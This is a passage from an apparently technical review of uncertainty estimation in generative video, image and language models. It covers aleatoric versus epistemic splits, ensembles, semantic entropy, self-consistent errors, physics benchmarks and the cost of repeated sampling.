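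Mei and colleagues tested the scores separately. To test the aleatoric score, they took the tasks with the lowest epistemic scores and measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric score and accuracy, the average CLIP similarity to the real video. To test the epistemic score, they did the reverse. All four correlations were negative, as they should be, at these confidence levels:

| Dataset | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
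|---|---|---|
| Panda-70M | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| VidGen-1M | 92.3% | 91.7% |

Only the epistemic score on Panda-70M passes the usual 95% threshold. Mei and colleagues don't give the sizes of the subsets, so the strength of the correlations is unknown. They describe the other score in each subset as almost zero, but zero has no special meaning for differential entropies like these, so this means only that the selected tasks scored lower than the rest.

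On VidGen-1M, both scores reached a higher confidence level on their subsets than the 89.9% the total reached on the whole dataset. Since a smaller sample needs a stronger correlation to reach the same level, the separate scores may be more informative than their sum. The choice of cutoff for the subsets could also have raised their confidence levels.

These tests check whether each score is associated with low accuracy, but not whether the two scores measure different things. Two rough measures of the same general difficulty could pass both tests. A more telling experiment would use vague and detailed prompts about both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the scores separate the two causes, the aleatoric score should rise mainly with vagueness and the epistemic score mainly with unfamiliarity. Franchi and colleagues use caption precision to measure vagueness and recall to measure missing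 knowledge, and these measures need the same check.

### Is the remaining variation ignorance?

Even if a better formula isolated the variation that remains after clarification, it would be doubtful whether this variation shows a lack of knowledge. The fuller prompt about a cat that licks its paws and meows still leaves the cat's color, the room and the light open, so even a perfect generator would produce varied videos. Mei and colleagues list randomness in the physical world as a source of uncertainty, but their split does not treat it separately.

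For some prompts, the correct amount of variation can be calculated. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six image-to-video models, giving them a starting picture and a prompt for scenes such as a die roll or a ball falling through rows of pegs. Each model made 32 videos of each of nine scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the outcomes and agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample. In 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, the outcomes differed significantly from the correct distribution.

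In one scene, a person walks up to a T-junction and should turn left or right equally often. The videos from Runway Gen-4.5 split almost evenly, 17 to 15, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. In all 32 videos from Veo 3.1, the person turned the same way, so the entropy is zero. Reading leftover entropy as ignorance would make Runway look more ignorant than Veo, even though only Runway's distribution is right. On the die roll, Veo 3.1 also produced the same face every time, although the correct entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

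The split also depends on how much detail the clarifier adds. If the fuller prompts for the T-junction don't mention a direction, S-QUBED counts the variation in direction as epistemic. If half of them specify left and half specify right, the same variation comes from the prompts, so S-QUBED counts it as aleatoric, even though the generator hasn't changed.

This matters less for short factual questions with one right answer. Hou and colleagues call the leftover entropy epistemic only because they assume that ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this reading "diverges from the traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty".

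The traditional definition is Bayesian and concerns the model's parameters θ:

I(V; θ | l) = H(V | l) − E[H(V | l, θ)].

Here H(V | l) is the entropy of the outputs from all plausible parameter settings together, and E averages over those settings. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the difference as how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the output. If every plausible setting sends half the walkers left and half right, the difference is zero and the variation is purely aleatoric. If half the settings send every walker left and the other half send every walker right, the difference is 0.69 nats.

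*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that, by this definition, a single model with fixed parameters has no epistemic uncertainty. All of its entropy counts as aleatoric. S-QUBED samples one fixed model, so the variation that Mei and colleagues call epistemic would be aleatoric in the Bayesian sense. Scores with the same name from the two approaches therefore aren't comparable.

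The two approaches can be combined. If the clarifications don't depend on the parameters, then

H(V | l) = I(V; Z | l) + I(V; θ | Z) + H(V | Z, θ).

The first term is the variation due to the unclear prompt, the second is disagreement between plausible models given the same clear prompt, and the third is the variation that remains within one model, such as the color of the cat or the fall of the die. This three-way split is consistent with the argument in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also question the Bayesian terms, including both the use of mutual information and the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total.

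### Disagreement between models

Estimating the Bayesian quantity requires several plausible versions of the generator. Jazbec and colleagues got them by varying the last layer of a trained image model. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, instead trained an ensemble of five diffusion models on ImageNet categories. To save computation, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only the layer that turns a category label into an embedding, which reduced the trainable parameters per member from 456 million to 512 thousand.

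To measure uncertainty, one member first carries out all but the last of 200 denoising steps. All five members then take the last step from the same latent. If dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the results of members i and j, the estimate for M members is

Î = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ)].

The measure is zero if all five members agree and approaches ln 5, or 1.61 nats, as their results move far apart from one another. If three members agree on one result and two agree on another far away, it is 0.67 nats, the entropy of a three-to-two split.

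The estimate depends on the scale of the latents. The sampler adds no noise, so each member produces a single point, and the mutual information is strictly ln 5 whenever the five points differ at all. The exponential turns this into a graded score, but someone must still decide what distance counts as large, as with cosine thresholds.

To control how much each member could learn, Berry and colleagues trained it on one image per category for 100 categories, ten per category for another 100, 100 per category for a third group of 100, and all of the roughly 1,300 available per category for the remaining 700. The average estimate was lower for categories with more images. This is more direct evidence about missing knowledge than a correlation with accuracy, because the amount of data is known.

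The effect was uneven, though. When the members generated whole images separately from the same noise, the average structural similarity between their images was almost the same for categories with one training image (0.36) and ten (0.37), then rose to 0.41 with 100 images and 0.51 with all their images. The fixed network also limits what the members can disagree about. If its original training covered all of ImageNet, as seems likely, the ensemble mainly measures uncertainty about what a label refers to rather than how to draw that thing.

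*EMoE* avoids training an ensemble by using a mixture-of-experts model, which normally blends the outputs of several sub-networks, called experts. It separates four experts at an early layer and gives them the same prompt and starting noise. After one denoising step, before the model has drawn the image, it computes the variance across the four experts at each of 81,920 internal values and averages these variances to get the uncertainty score.

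The main test used 10,000 English image captions and their Finnish translations as prompts. Finnish is probably much rarer in the training data, and the average CLIP score, measured against the English caption, fell from 31.4 for English prompts to 16.4 for Finnish ones. The expert variance distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 57.1% for Berry and colleagues' method. A language detector would do this far better, but it wouldn't identify which Finnish prompts the model can handle. Of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", a word the two languages share, 47% were in the least uncertain quarter. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average CLIP score correlated at −0.79.

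The signal was much weaker within English. Across 40,000 captions, the average CLIP score fell only from 31.58 in the least uncertain quarter to 31.22 in the most uncertain. That drop is about 2% of the gap between English and Finnish, so the uncertainty score seems better at detecting a large gap in knowledge than at ranking ordinary prompts.

It is also unclear how closely expert disagreement matches the Bayesian definition. The four experts came from public models, including ones specialized in photographs, anime and fantasy art, and *EMoE* acknowledges that they aren't samples from a distribution over plausible parameters. The experts may disagree about style rather than content, though a second model built from four versions of Stable Diffusion ranked English prompts similarly, which makes this less of a concern. Variance is also only a proxy for mutual information. According to *(Implicit)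 Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two match loosely when each model's outputs follow a bell curve of roughly constant width, but diverge when the outputs form several clusters, as videos of "a cat doing something" would.

These experiments all used images, and applying the methods to large video models would be harder. *EMoE* estimates that training an ensemble of image models from scratch would cost about $600,000 per member. Even with almost all of the model kept fixed, each member of Berry and colleagues' ensemble took seven days to train on an A100 graphics processor. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed video generators don't provide. S-QUBED needs only the videos.

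For open video models, low-rank adaptation, which Berry and colleagues suggest, may be more practical. It trains small additions to a fixed network, so several versions could share most of their parameters. Berry and colleagues caution that it wasn't designed for ensembles, and it is unknown whether the versions would differ in the right places. Estimating all three terms of the combined formula would also take many samples. With ten fuller prompts, five versions of the model and ten videos from each combination, each original prompt would require 500 videos.

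## Does agreement among samples show that the output is right?

A user can know where a generator's uncertainty comes from and still not know whether a particular output is right. For trivia questions, researchers can test an uncertainty measure directly by checking whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Tests on images and video mostly use a substitute for correctness, which differs from study to study.

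### What counts as a failure

Franchi and colleagues note that the probability an image classifier gives each label relates directly to the chance of an error, but they describe text-to-image generation as less clear-cut. The table shows what counts as a failure in each of four tests.

| Test | What gets a score | What should go with high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy on trivia | A question | A wrong answer |
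| PUNC | A prompt | An unfamiliar subject |
| Jazbec and colleagues | An image | An image whose removal improves the set |
| S-QUBED | A prompt | Low similarity to one real video |

Results from these tests can't be ranked against each other. PUNC's best AUROC on microscopy prompts is above the average for semantic entropy in the *Nature* study, but the two numbers measure different things. PUNC's test counts every microscopy prompt as a bad case, and would do so even if the generator learned to draw microscope images perfectly. The other two tests don't produce an AUROC, since one gives an FID for a set of images and the other gives a rank correlation.

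Scores vary widely even among studies that all test for wrong answers. Semantic entropy averaged 79.0% in the *Nature* study but only 59.5% on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), which reached 82.5% by combining it with 30 other signals. Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration also depends on the choice of test questions. They found that models that looked well calibrated gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

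One real video is a particularly poor standard for an open prompt. Comparing outputs with it penalizes correct videos that differ from it and can hide a lack of variety. Suppose a prompt allows four equally good actions, and a generated video has a similarity of 0.9 to the real one if the actions match and 0.6 if they don't. A perfect generator that shows each action equally often averages 0.675, while one that always shows the real video's action averages 0.9.

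Suppose another generator shows the same action every time. It scores 0.9 if the real video shows that action and 0.6 if not, so its average over many such prompts is also 0.675. Similarity to one real video therefore can't distinguish a generator with full variety from one with none.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement among samples is misleading when a generator makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model might always show Albert Einstein when asked for "Jeff Einstein".

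In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They asked a language model questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The model answered each question 16 times, once with greedy decoding and 15 times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed each other. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 36% to 54%, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors.

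The second range follows almost entirely from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, so no right answer can have a lower one. At best the two tie, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. (The few results slightly above 50% presumably reflect small differences in sampling or grouping.) This puts a ceiling on any measure that looks only at disagreement. If a share c of the errors are self-consistent and all the other errors rank above every right answer, the AUROC is at most

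1 − c/2.

The ceiling matters more as models improve. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on SciQ, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors and a larger one makes 15, and ten of each model's errors are self-consistent. The ceiling then falls from 83% for the small model to 67% for the larger one, so semantic entropy can look worse on the better model.

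Measures that don't depend on disagreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. P(true), a model's rating of its own answer, scored between 67% and 85% on inconsistent errors but between 53% and 75% on self-consistent ones. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

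Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, found a similar limit when detecting errors in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to WikiQA, a set of questions with human-checked answers. They used 1,040 questions to fit each detector, 140 to set its threshold and 293 to test it. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers per question and used logistic regression to convert the entropy into a probability of error. Two other detectors learned from the reference answers how far the model's answers tend to differ from them. As Tian and Shen allowed more false alarms, those two came close to catching every error, while the share caught by semantic entropy leveled off well below that.

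Ties probably explain this plateau. The error probability depends only on the entropy, so all questions with zero entropy get the same value, and any threshold flags either all of them or none. In one of Tian and Shen's examples, the model said that a Blink-182 album cover shows the band members, whereas the reference answer names an actress. The model's answer got an error probability of 2.8%, the same as an acceptable answer about people meters, which measure television audiences.

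The example also shows a weakness in the labels. Blink-182 has released several albums, and the question doesn't say which one it means. Tian and Shen counted an answer as wrong if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's was below 0.3, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers about a different album.

### One false claim leads to another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked in long answers for errors that sampling misses. Qwen3 models wrote 25 responses to each open-ended prompt. Claude then split the responses into claims and used web search to mark each claim as supported or unsupported. For each claim, an entailment model labeled each of the 25 responses as supporting it, contradicting it or neither, and the claim's score was the entropy of these labels. The table compares the first claim in a run of unsupported claims with the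 rest of the run.

| Model | Entropy, first claim (nats) | Entropy, later claims (nats) | First claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were almost four times as many of them. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing confidently from its own invention as if it were true. In Qwen3-8B responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim followed another unsupported one 50% of the time and followed a supported one 29% of the time.

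Chakrabarti also compared each model's token probabilities with those of a larger Qwen3 model. After the first unsupported claim began, the smaller model's token entropy fell halfway back to its usual level in less than one token, while the spread of the smaller model's disagreement with the larger one took three to five tokens. A measure computed only from a model's own outputs can't detect this disagreement. But the larger model is only a stand-in for the truth and can also be wrong.

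The experiment doesn't establish that semantic entropy fails to detect the later false claims. Their scores were lower but not zero, and the AUROC can't be calculated without scores for supported claims. The scores may also have dropped because all 25 responses started from the original prompt rather than from the first false claim. A detail invented to fit an earlier false claim may appear in hardly any of them, so nearly all the labels are "neither" and the entropy is close to zero. The score is then low because the other responses don't mention the claim, not because they repeat it. Counting the responses that support the claim would distinguish the two cases.

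Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only to detect confabulations, which change from one sample to the next, so a poor AUROC on self-consistent errors doesn't contradict their original claim. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the same distinction for SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares samples. But users of semantic entropy see only its value, not the kind of error. High entropy is a good reason to check an answer, but low entropy is reassuring only if the model rarely repeats mistakes on questions of that kind.

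### Do video generators repeat their mistakes?

Video generators still make many physical errors. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026), people checked one clip for each of 268 prompts against a list of physical statements. Seedance 2.0's clips satisfied every statement for 66% of the prompts, Kling 3.0 Omni's for 34% and Veo 3.1's for 22%. None of the four open models did so for more than 10%.

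One clip per prompt can't show directly whether errors repeat, but the failure rate gives a lower bound on the share of prompts where repeated clips would all fail. If Veo 3.1 had the same 78% chance of failing on each prompt, ten independent clips would all fail on about 8% of prompts (0.78¹⁰). If some prompts are harder than others and the average failure rate is still 78%, the share must be higher. If each clip were scored only as "pass" or "fail", the entropy for all these prompts would be zero.

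Sadeghi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave six video models, 32 times each, a scene with a double pendulum, in which one rigid rod swings from the end of another. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected a video if the rods deformed or broke, or if extra parts appeared. No model produced more than three acceptable videos, and three models produced none. For those three, the answers to "Does the pendulum keep its shape?" would agree perfectly because the pendulum never keeps its shape. People accepted two of 18 videos that Gemini had rejected, so it was slightly too strict, but most of the failures were real.

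In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured how fast balls fall in generated videos. They gave each model 75 starting pictures of a ball at a known height h, with four seeds per picture, and used the fall time t to compute the implied gravity, 2h/t². The averages ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. Adding exact heights and distances to the prompt made no significant difference.

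A model might show everything in slow motion, so Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested videos of two balls dropped at once from different heights. At any playback speed, the fall times t and heights h should satisfy t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂, so a ball that falls four times as far should take twice as long. Most models broke this rule too.

Whether these samples agree depends on the question asked about them. A judge asked whether the ball falls too slowly would probably answer yes for most of the videos, so the entropy of the answers would be low. But the measured accelerations varied widely, even after Thozhiyoor and colleagues corrected each model's average speed, so uncertainty would be high if measured from the exact motion.

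In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave older open video models a first frame and a prompt that specified a physical quantity, then tracked the object to recover the value the video actually showed. When they asked CogVideoX for different values of gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², one seed produced about 11.4 and another about 7.1, whatever value they requested. This disagreement between seeds is a useful warning, but it is the same for every request, so it can't show which request the model has met.

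Khanbayov and Kurban prompted video models for a bouncing ball and varied how much of its speed the ball should keep at each bounce. A ball that keeps 60% should rise to 36% of its starting height, but in every CogVideoX clip they could track, the ball kept 97% to 100% of its speed, whatever the prompt specified. DynamiCrafter's results were almost the same. The seeds agreed even when the motion was wrong, which is the closest video counterpart of a self-consistent error. The evidence is limited because, for the more ordinary requests, only 5% of the CogVideoX clips and 25% of the DynamiCrafter clips were trackable, and the simple drawn scenes were unlike most training videos.

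### Changing the spread without changing knowledge

Sampling settings can make a generator's outputs more or less alike without changing its parameters. For text generators, the main setting is temperature. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.62 nats.

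Image and video models have a similar setting called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network computes one direction with the prompt, v(x), and one without it, v(∅). The sampler then uses

v(∅) + w[v(x) − v(∅)],

where w is the guidance strength. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary sampling with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The samples then come roughly from a distribution proportional to p(y | x)ʷ p(y)¹⁻ʷ. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the prompt and are equally likely without it, a guidance strength of 6 changes them to 0.92 and 0.08. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.28 nats.

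Sadeghi and colleagues measured the effect on Cosmos3-Super. They made 32 videos of a die roll at each of seven guidance strengths, all from the same picture and prompt. Distance from a fair die is the share of rolls that would have to change to make all six faces equally common.

| Guidance strength | Videos with a readable result | Distance from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
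| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

At a guidance strength of 1.0, only 21 videos had a readable result, and 21 rolls of a fair die would have an average distance of about 0.20 by chance. The same model can look like a fair die or a heavily loaded one, depending on the guidance strength. Lower guidance also has a drawback, since about a third of the videos at 1.0 were unusable.

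A narrow spread also doesn't show that a model can't produce the missing outcomes. When the prompt didn't specify a result, the die landed on one in 56% of Seedance 2.0's videos and on two in only 3%. When Sadeghi and colleagues asked for a two, it appeared in three of five videos. Other models did seem unable to produce some faces. HappyHorse never produced a two, three, four or six in 30 attempts, although the prompts asked for each five times.

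Training on human preferences can also narrow the spread. A common objective rewards outputs that people like but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original distribution. The ideal result is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model shows a cat jumping and a cat eating equally often, and people give the jump a reward one point higher. With β = 0.5, the jump becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the meal. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37 nats, even though both videos were right and the model has learned nothing new about cats. Preference training can also teach a model to avoid real mistakes, in which case the narrower spread is informative.

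Few-step distillation, which trains a generator to work in fewer denoising steps, changes the generator's parameters. *Data-Forcing Distillation* showed that how much variety remains in the samples depends on the training method. Two fast versions of the same generator can therefore get different uncertainty scores even if they have learned the same information.

Automatic prompt rewriting can increase or reduce the spread among samples. If a rewriter turns "a cat doing something" into one detailed description and reuses it, the videos become more alike. If it writes a new description for each run, differences between the descriptions add to the video model's own variation. Sadeghi and colleagues left prompt expansion on for WAN-2.7; the interfaces of the other five models had no such setting.

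Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt would miss the variation that small changes in the input can cause. *CRONOS* (2026) tested open video models on short clips of simple physical events and reported that, for MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5, changing the object's color affected video quality at least as much as changing the seed.

A comparison of two generators therefore needs the same final prompts (after any rewriting), starting pictures, number of samples, clip length, resolution and judge. Matching the guidance strength isn't enough, because the same value, such as 6, can have different effects in two models. It would be fairer to vary the guidance in both and compare their spread at settings where the same share of outputs is usable. This is impossible for many commercial models. Sadeghi and colleagues couldn't adjust the guidance in any of the five they tested.

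### A common test for text, images and video

A fair comparison of text, image and video models would test them on the same facts. For example, a language model could answer "Does an ice cube float or sink in water?", an image model could draw an ice cube at rest in a glass of water, and a video model could show someone dropping one into a glass of water. The facts would need visible outcomes, which rules out many trivia questions.

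*PVBench* (2026) is a partial precedent. Each of its 600 groups pairs a task for text-to-video models with a matching task for models that start from an image. The image comes from the description of the first frame, so both tasks begin with the same scene.

A judge would then answer the same fixed questions about every output. For the ice cube, the judge could be asked whether the output includes an ice cube in water and whether the ice ends up at the surface. The questions need to be this specific. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,920 yes-or-no questions about 1,115 physical scenes. When one general question about plausibility replaced each of them, the judges' accuracy fell to chance. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, a judge that rated plausibility from 1 to 5 gave the top score to a clip that dissolved into noise and the lowest to a clip of a clean fall.

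*SemComp-Bench* (2026) uses one general question about physical violations, but with detailed rules for the judge. Any visible violation counts, however brief, and the judge may answer "no" only after checking the whole video. Adding the same rules to specific questions could help a judge catch errors that last only a few frames.

The error labels should be "right", "wrong" and "not shown". The third label matters because a video can avoid physical errors by leaving out the event. In *PhyRubric*'s (2026) test, only about 23% of videos fully showed the requested event, and roughly three quarters of those had plausible physics. *PhyRubric* treats avoidance as a failure to understand physics, since its prompts state the outcome. But a generator may leave out an event because it follows instructions badly, so a separate label is safer.

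For each fact, every generator would produce eleven outputs. Researchers would pick one at random to label for error and compute the uncertainty score from the other ten. This doesn't require greedy decoding, which most image and video generators don't have. If six of the ten videos show floating ice, two show ice on the bottom and two show no ice, the entropy of the answers is 0.95 nats. Researchers could also compute caption entropy or average cosine distance from the same ten outputs, then compare all the measures on the same labels.

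People should label the eleventh output. If the automatic judge also labelled this output, it might misread the same difficult scenes both times, which would raise both the entropy and the number of apparent errors. The AUROC would then partly measure how hard the outputs are to read.

The results should also include the share of errors in which all eleven outputs give the same wrong answer. If this share is 20% in text and 60% in video, the AUROC can be at most 90% in text and 70% in video. A score of 68% would then be close to the best that any measure of disagreement could achieve in video, but well below the best possible in text.

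Finally, the test should include some items with several right outcomes, such as the roll of a die. Without them, it would favor measures that treat all variation among samples as uncertainty.

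## What does an estimate cost, and can repeated sampling be avoided?

Ten short answers cost very little to generate, so repeated sampling is mostly an inconvenience for text. Videos are expensive, and S-QUBED needs a hundred of them for each prompt. Generating fewer videos saves money, but an entropy estimate from only a few samples is inaccurate.

### What a few samples can show

The count-based entropy of N samples can't exceed ln N, which is 2.303 nats for ten samples and 1.386 for four. If a video model generates videos of a die roll and each of the six faces is equally likely, the true entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, so four videos can't give the right value. Ten videos can't either, since their most even split over the six faces gives 1.75 nats. Their estimate is usually lower still, because small samples miss some faces and repeat others by chance.

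| Videos of a fair die | Highest possible entropy (nats) | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.77 |

Entropy estimates fall further below the true value when there are more possible outcomes. With ten samples, the average shortfall is 0.30 nats for a die roll and 0.05 for a coin toss. This narrows the gaps between the estimates for different prompts, and it can reverse their order if the prompts get different numbers of samples. For example, the estimate averages 1.06 nats from four videos of a die roll and 1.22 from ten videos of an event with four equally likely outcomes, although the die roll has the higher true entropy.

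Even in text, sampling often misses some possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a case where the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. They calculate that with more than four possible meanings, ten samples will miss at least one on average.

The Chao–Shen correction estimates the unseen share from the number of groups with one member. It fails when every sample is alone in its group, which can easily happen with videos. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) instead looks for an unseen share that, if correct, would also be the average share missed by a new set of ten samples. In simulations with ten samples, this method had the lowest average error whenever there were more outcomes than samples. However, it needs an estimate of the number of outcomes, which ten samples can't reliably provide when there are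 more than about 35 outcomes. McCabe and Huang also note that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

### Ten answers or a hundred videos

Mei and colleagues considered testing S-QUBED on Veo 3, which at the time allowed only 5 to 20 videos a month. Testing a single prompt would have taken 5 to 20 months.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough comparison of the computation needed to sample text and video. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token or video patch. If a language model with 8 billion parameters processes a 20-token question and generates ten 20-token answers, it performs about 3.5 trillion operations. The smallest version of Wan2.1 has only 1.3 billion parameters, but an 81-frame clip at 832 × 480 pixels contains about 33,000 patches, and the network processes all of them at each of 50 steps. One clip takes about 4,300 trillion operations,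 and 100 clips take more than 100,000 times as many as the ten answers. The real gap is wider because this count omits attention, which compares patches with each other and accounts for a large part of the computation in video.

A faster generator would reduce the computation needed for each sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation*, trained a student model that needs four steps instead of Wan2.1's 50. A hundred videos from the student would take 400 runs of the network, the same number as eight videos from Wan2.1. But distillation can change how much samples vary, so the spread of the student's videos might not match that of the original model's.

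The training method produces its own uncertainty signal, U. It mixes a real video with two different sets of noise, and the original model takes one denoising step from each mixture. The student predicts the finished video from each result, and the average of the two predictions becomes its target. The student also predicts the finished video from one of the two mixtures. U is the squared difference between this prediction and the target at each place and moment in the video.

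Training weights each region by exp(−U/Ū), where U is the region's uncertainty and Ū is the average uncertainty over the video. A region with average uncertainty gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the average gets 0.05. The student scored 0.556 on VBench 2.0, a test of video quality, compared with 0.452 for the original model and 0.527 for the best competing fast method.

Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the most uncertain of 300 generated videos, and the average LPIPS error of the rest fell. Removing videos at random had little effect, so the uncertainty estimate tracks visual error. But the estimate is highest where the picture changes quickly, as in flowing water or the moving shadows of leaves, and they found that it does not track the complexity of the content. It is probably a poor guide to whether the video shows the right event.

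### Getting more from each sample

In text, better statistics can reduce the number of samples. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a belief about how probability might be divided among the meanings and update it after each answer. If there are K possible meanings and c_j of the N answers have meaning j, the expected entropy is

E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1), summed over the meanings.

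Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and α sets the strength of the initial belief. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two answers that agree give an expected entropy of 0.46 nats, and ten that agree give 0.25. The count-based entropy is zero in both cases, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten.

Token probabilities further constrain the entropy estimate. If one sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95. With two possible meanings, the entropy can be at most 0.20 nats. The method can therefore produce a useful estimate from a single answer. It can also stop sampling as soon as its entropy estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer samples than hard ones.

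Ciosek and colleagues tested three language models on four sets of questions. On average, their method needed 41% fewer samples than earlier estimators of semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. With two samples, its AUROC averaged 74.9%, compared with 67.7% for the count-based version. With five samples, the difference was smaller, at 78.1% compared with 76.5%.

The updating formula and the stopping rule would work for video, because they need only group counts, which could come from asking fixed questions about each video. But a diffusion model would have no output probabilities to narrow the estimate. Ciosek and colleagues say that using the probabilities is key to their results, so the saving would probably be smaller. Even a 41% saving would still require 59 of S-QUBED's 100 videos.

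The method also needs a one-time training step, in which it learns how many meanings to expect from 200 questions with 100 answers each. Matching this for video would mean generating 20,000 videos, half as many as Mei and colleagues generated for all their experiments.

### Predicting the spread from one run

A language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between its input and output, can indicate how much its answers would vary. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) recorded a hidden state for each question, sampled ten answers, and labeled the question as having high or low semantic entropy. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state. For a new question, the trained classifier needs only one generated answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the question's last token.

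The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 70% and 95%. Some of the best results may come from recognizing the type of question, since yes-or-no questions have fewer possible answers. In a more convincing test, each TriviaQA question came with a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though it was trained without such passages.

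Kossen and colleagues compared how well these probes and probes trained directly on whether answers were right detect wrong answers. The two did about equally well on familiar kinds of question, but on new kinds the entropy probes were 8 to 11 percentage points better with three smaller models. The entropy probes still did worse than methods that draw ten samples. Because the probes learn to predict disagreement among a model's answers, they should also miss errors that the model repeats every time.

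A direct video counterpart would use the network's state at an early denoising step to predict how much the videos for a prompt would vary. It would require many videos per prompt only during training. *EMoE* does something similar for images by comparing experts after one denoising step.

*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) instead predicts physical plausibility. It trained simple classifiers on the internal features of video diffusion models, using human-labeled videos. Plausible and implausible videos were partly separable even under heavy noise, before the network could produce a clear picture. This was also true among videos from a single generator, so the classifiers were not relying only on recognizing which generator made each video. The method is closer to a probe for right answers than to one for semantic entropy, so it may have the same difficulty with new kinds of material.

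### Training a video model to mark its errors

C3, the method in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (December 2025), adds a confidence predictor to a controllable video model. The video model predicts future frames from the current camera view and a sequence of robot actions. Its training data also contain a recording of what happened.

The recording makes it much easier to define a correct video than with an open prompt, where a correct video can look nothing like the reference. If a robot arm starts at a known position and closes its gripper on a pot, few futures are plausible, so the recorded one is a reasonable standard. It is still imperfect, because the pot could slip or an object could be hidden from the camera.

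C3 compares the predicted and recorded videos in latent space, and counts each number in the predicted latent as right if it is within a threshold ε of the recorded value. A small transformer predicts the probability that each number is right, using features from near the end of the video network, the robot's actions and the noise level. In the most flexible version, a user can choose ε after training. To avoid generating a complete video for every training example, C3 compares the predicted and correct denoising directions and rescales the difference.

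The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so the predictor does best on average by giving the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the predicted confidence and y is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a region is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a confidence of 0.5 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.0. The loss trains only the confidence predictor, so it doesn't change the videos.

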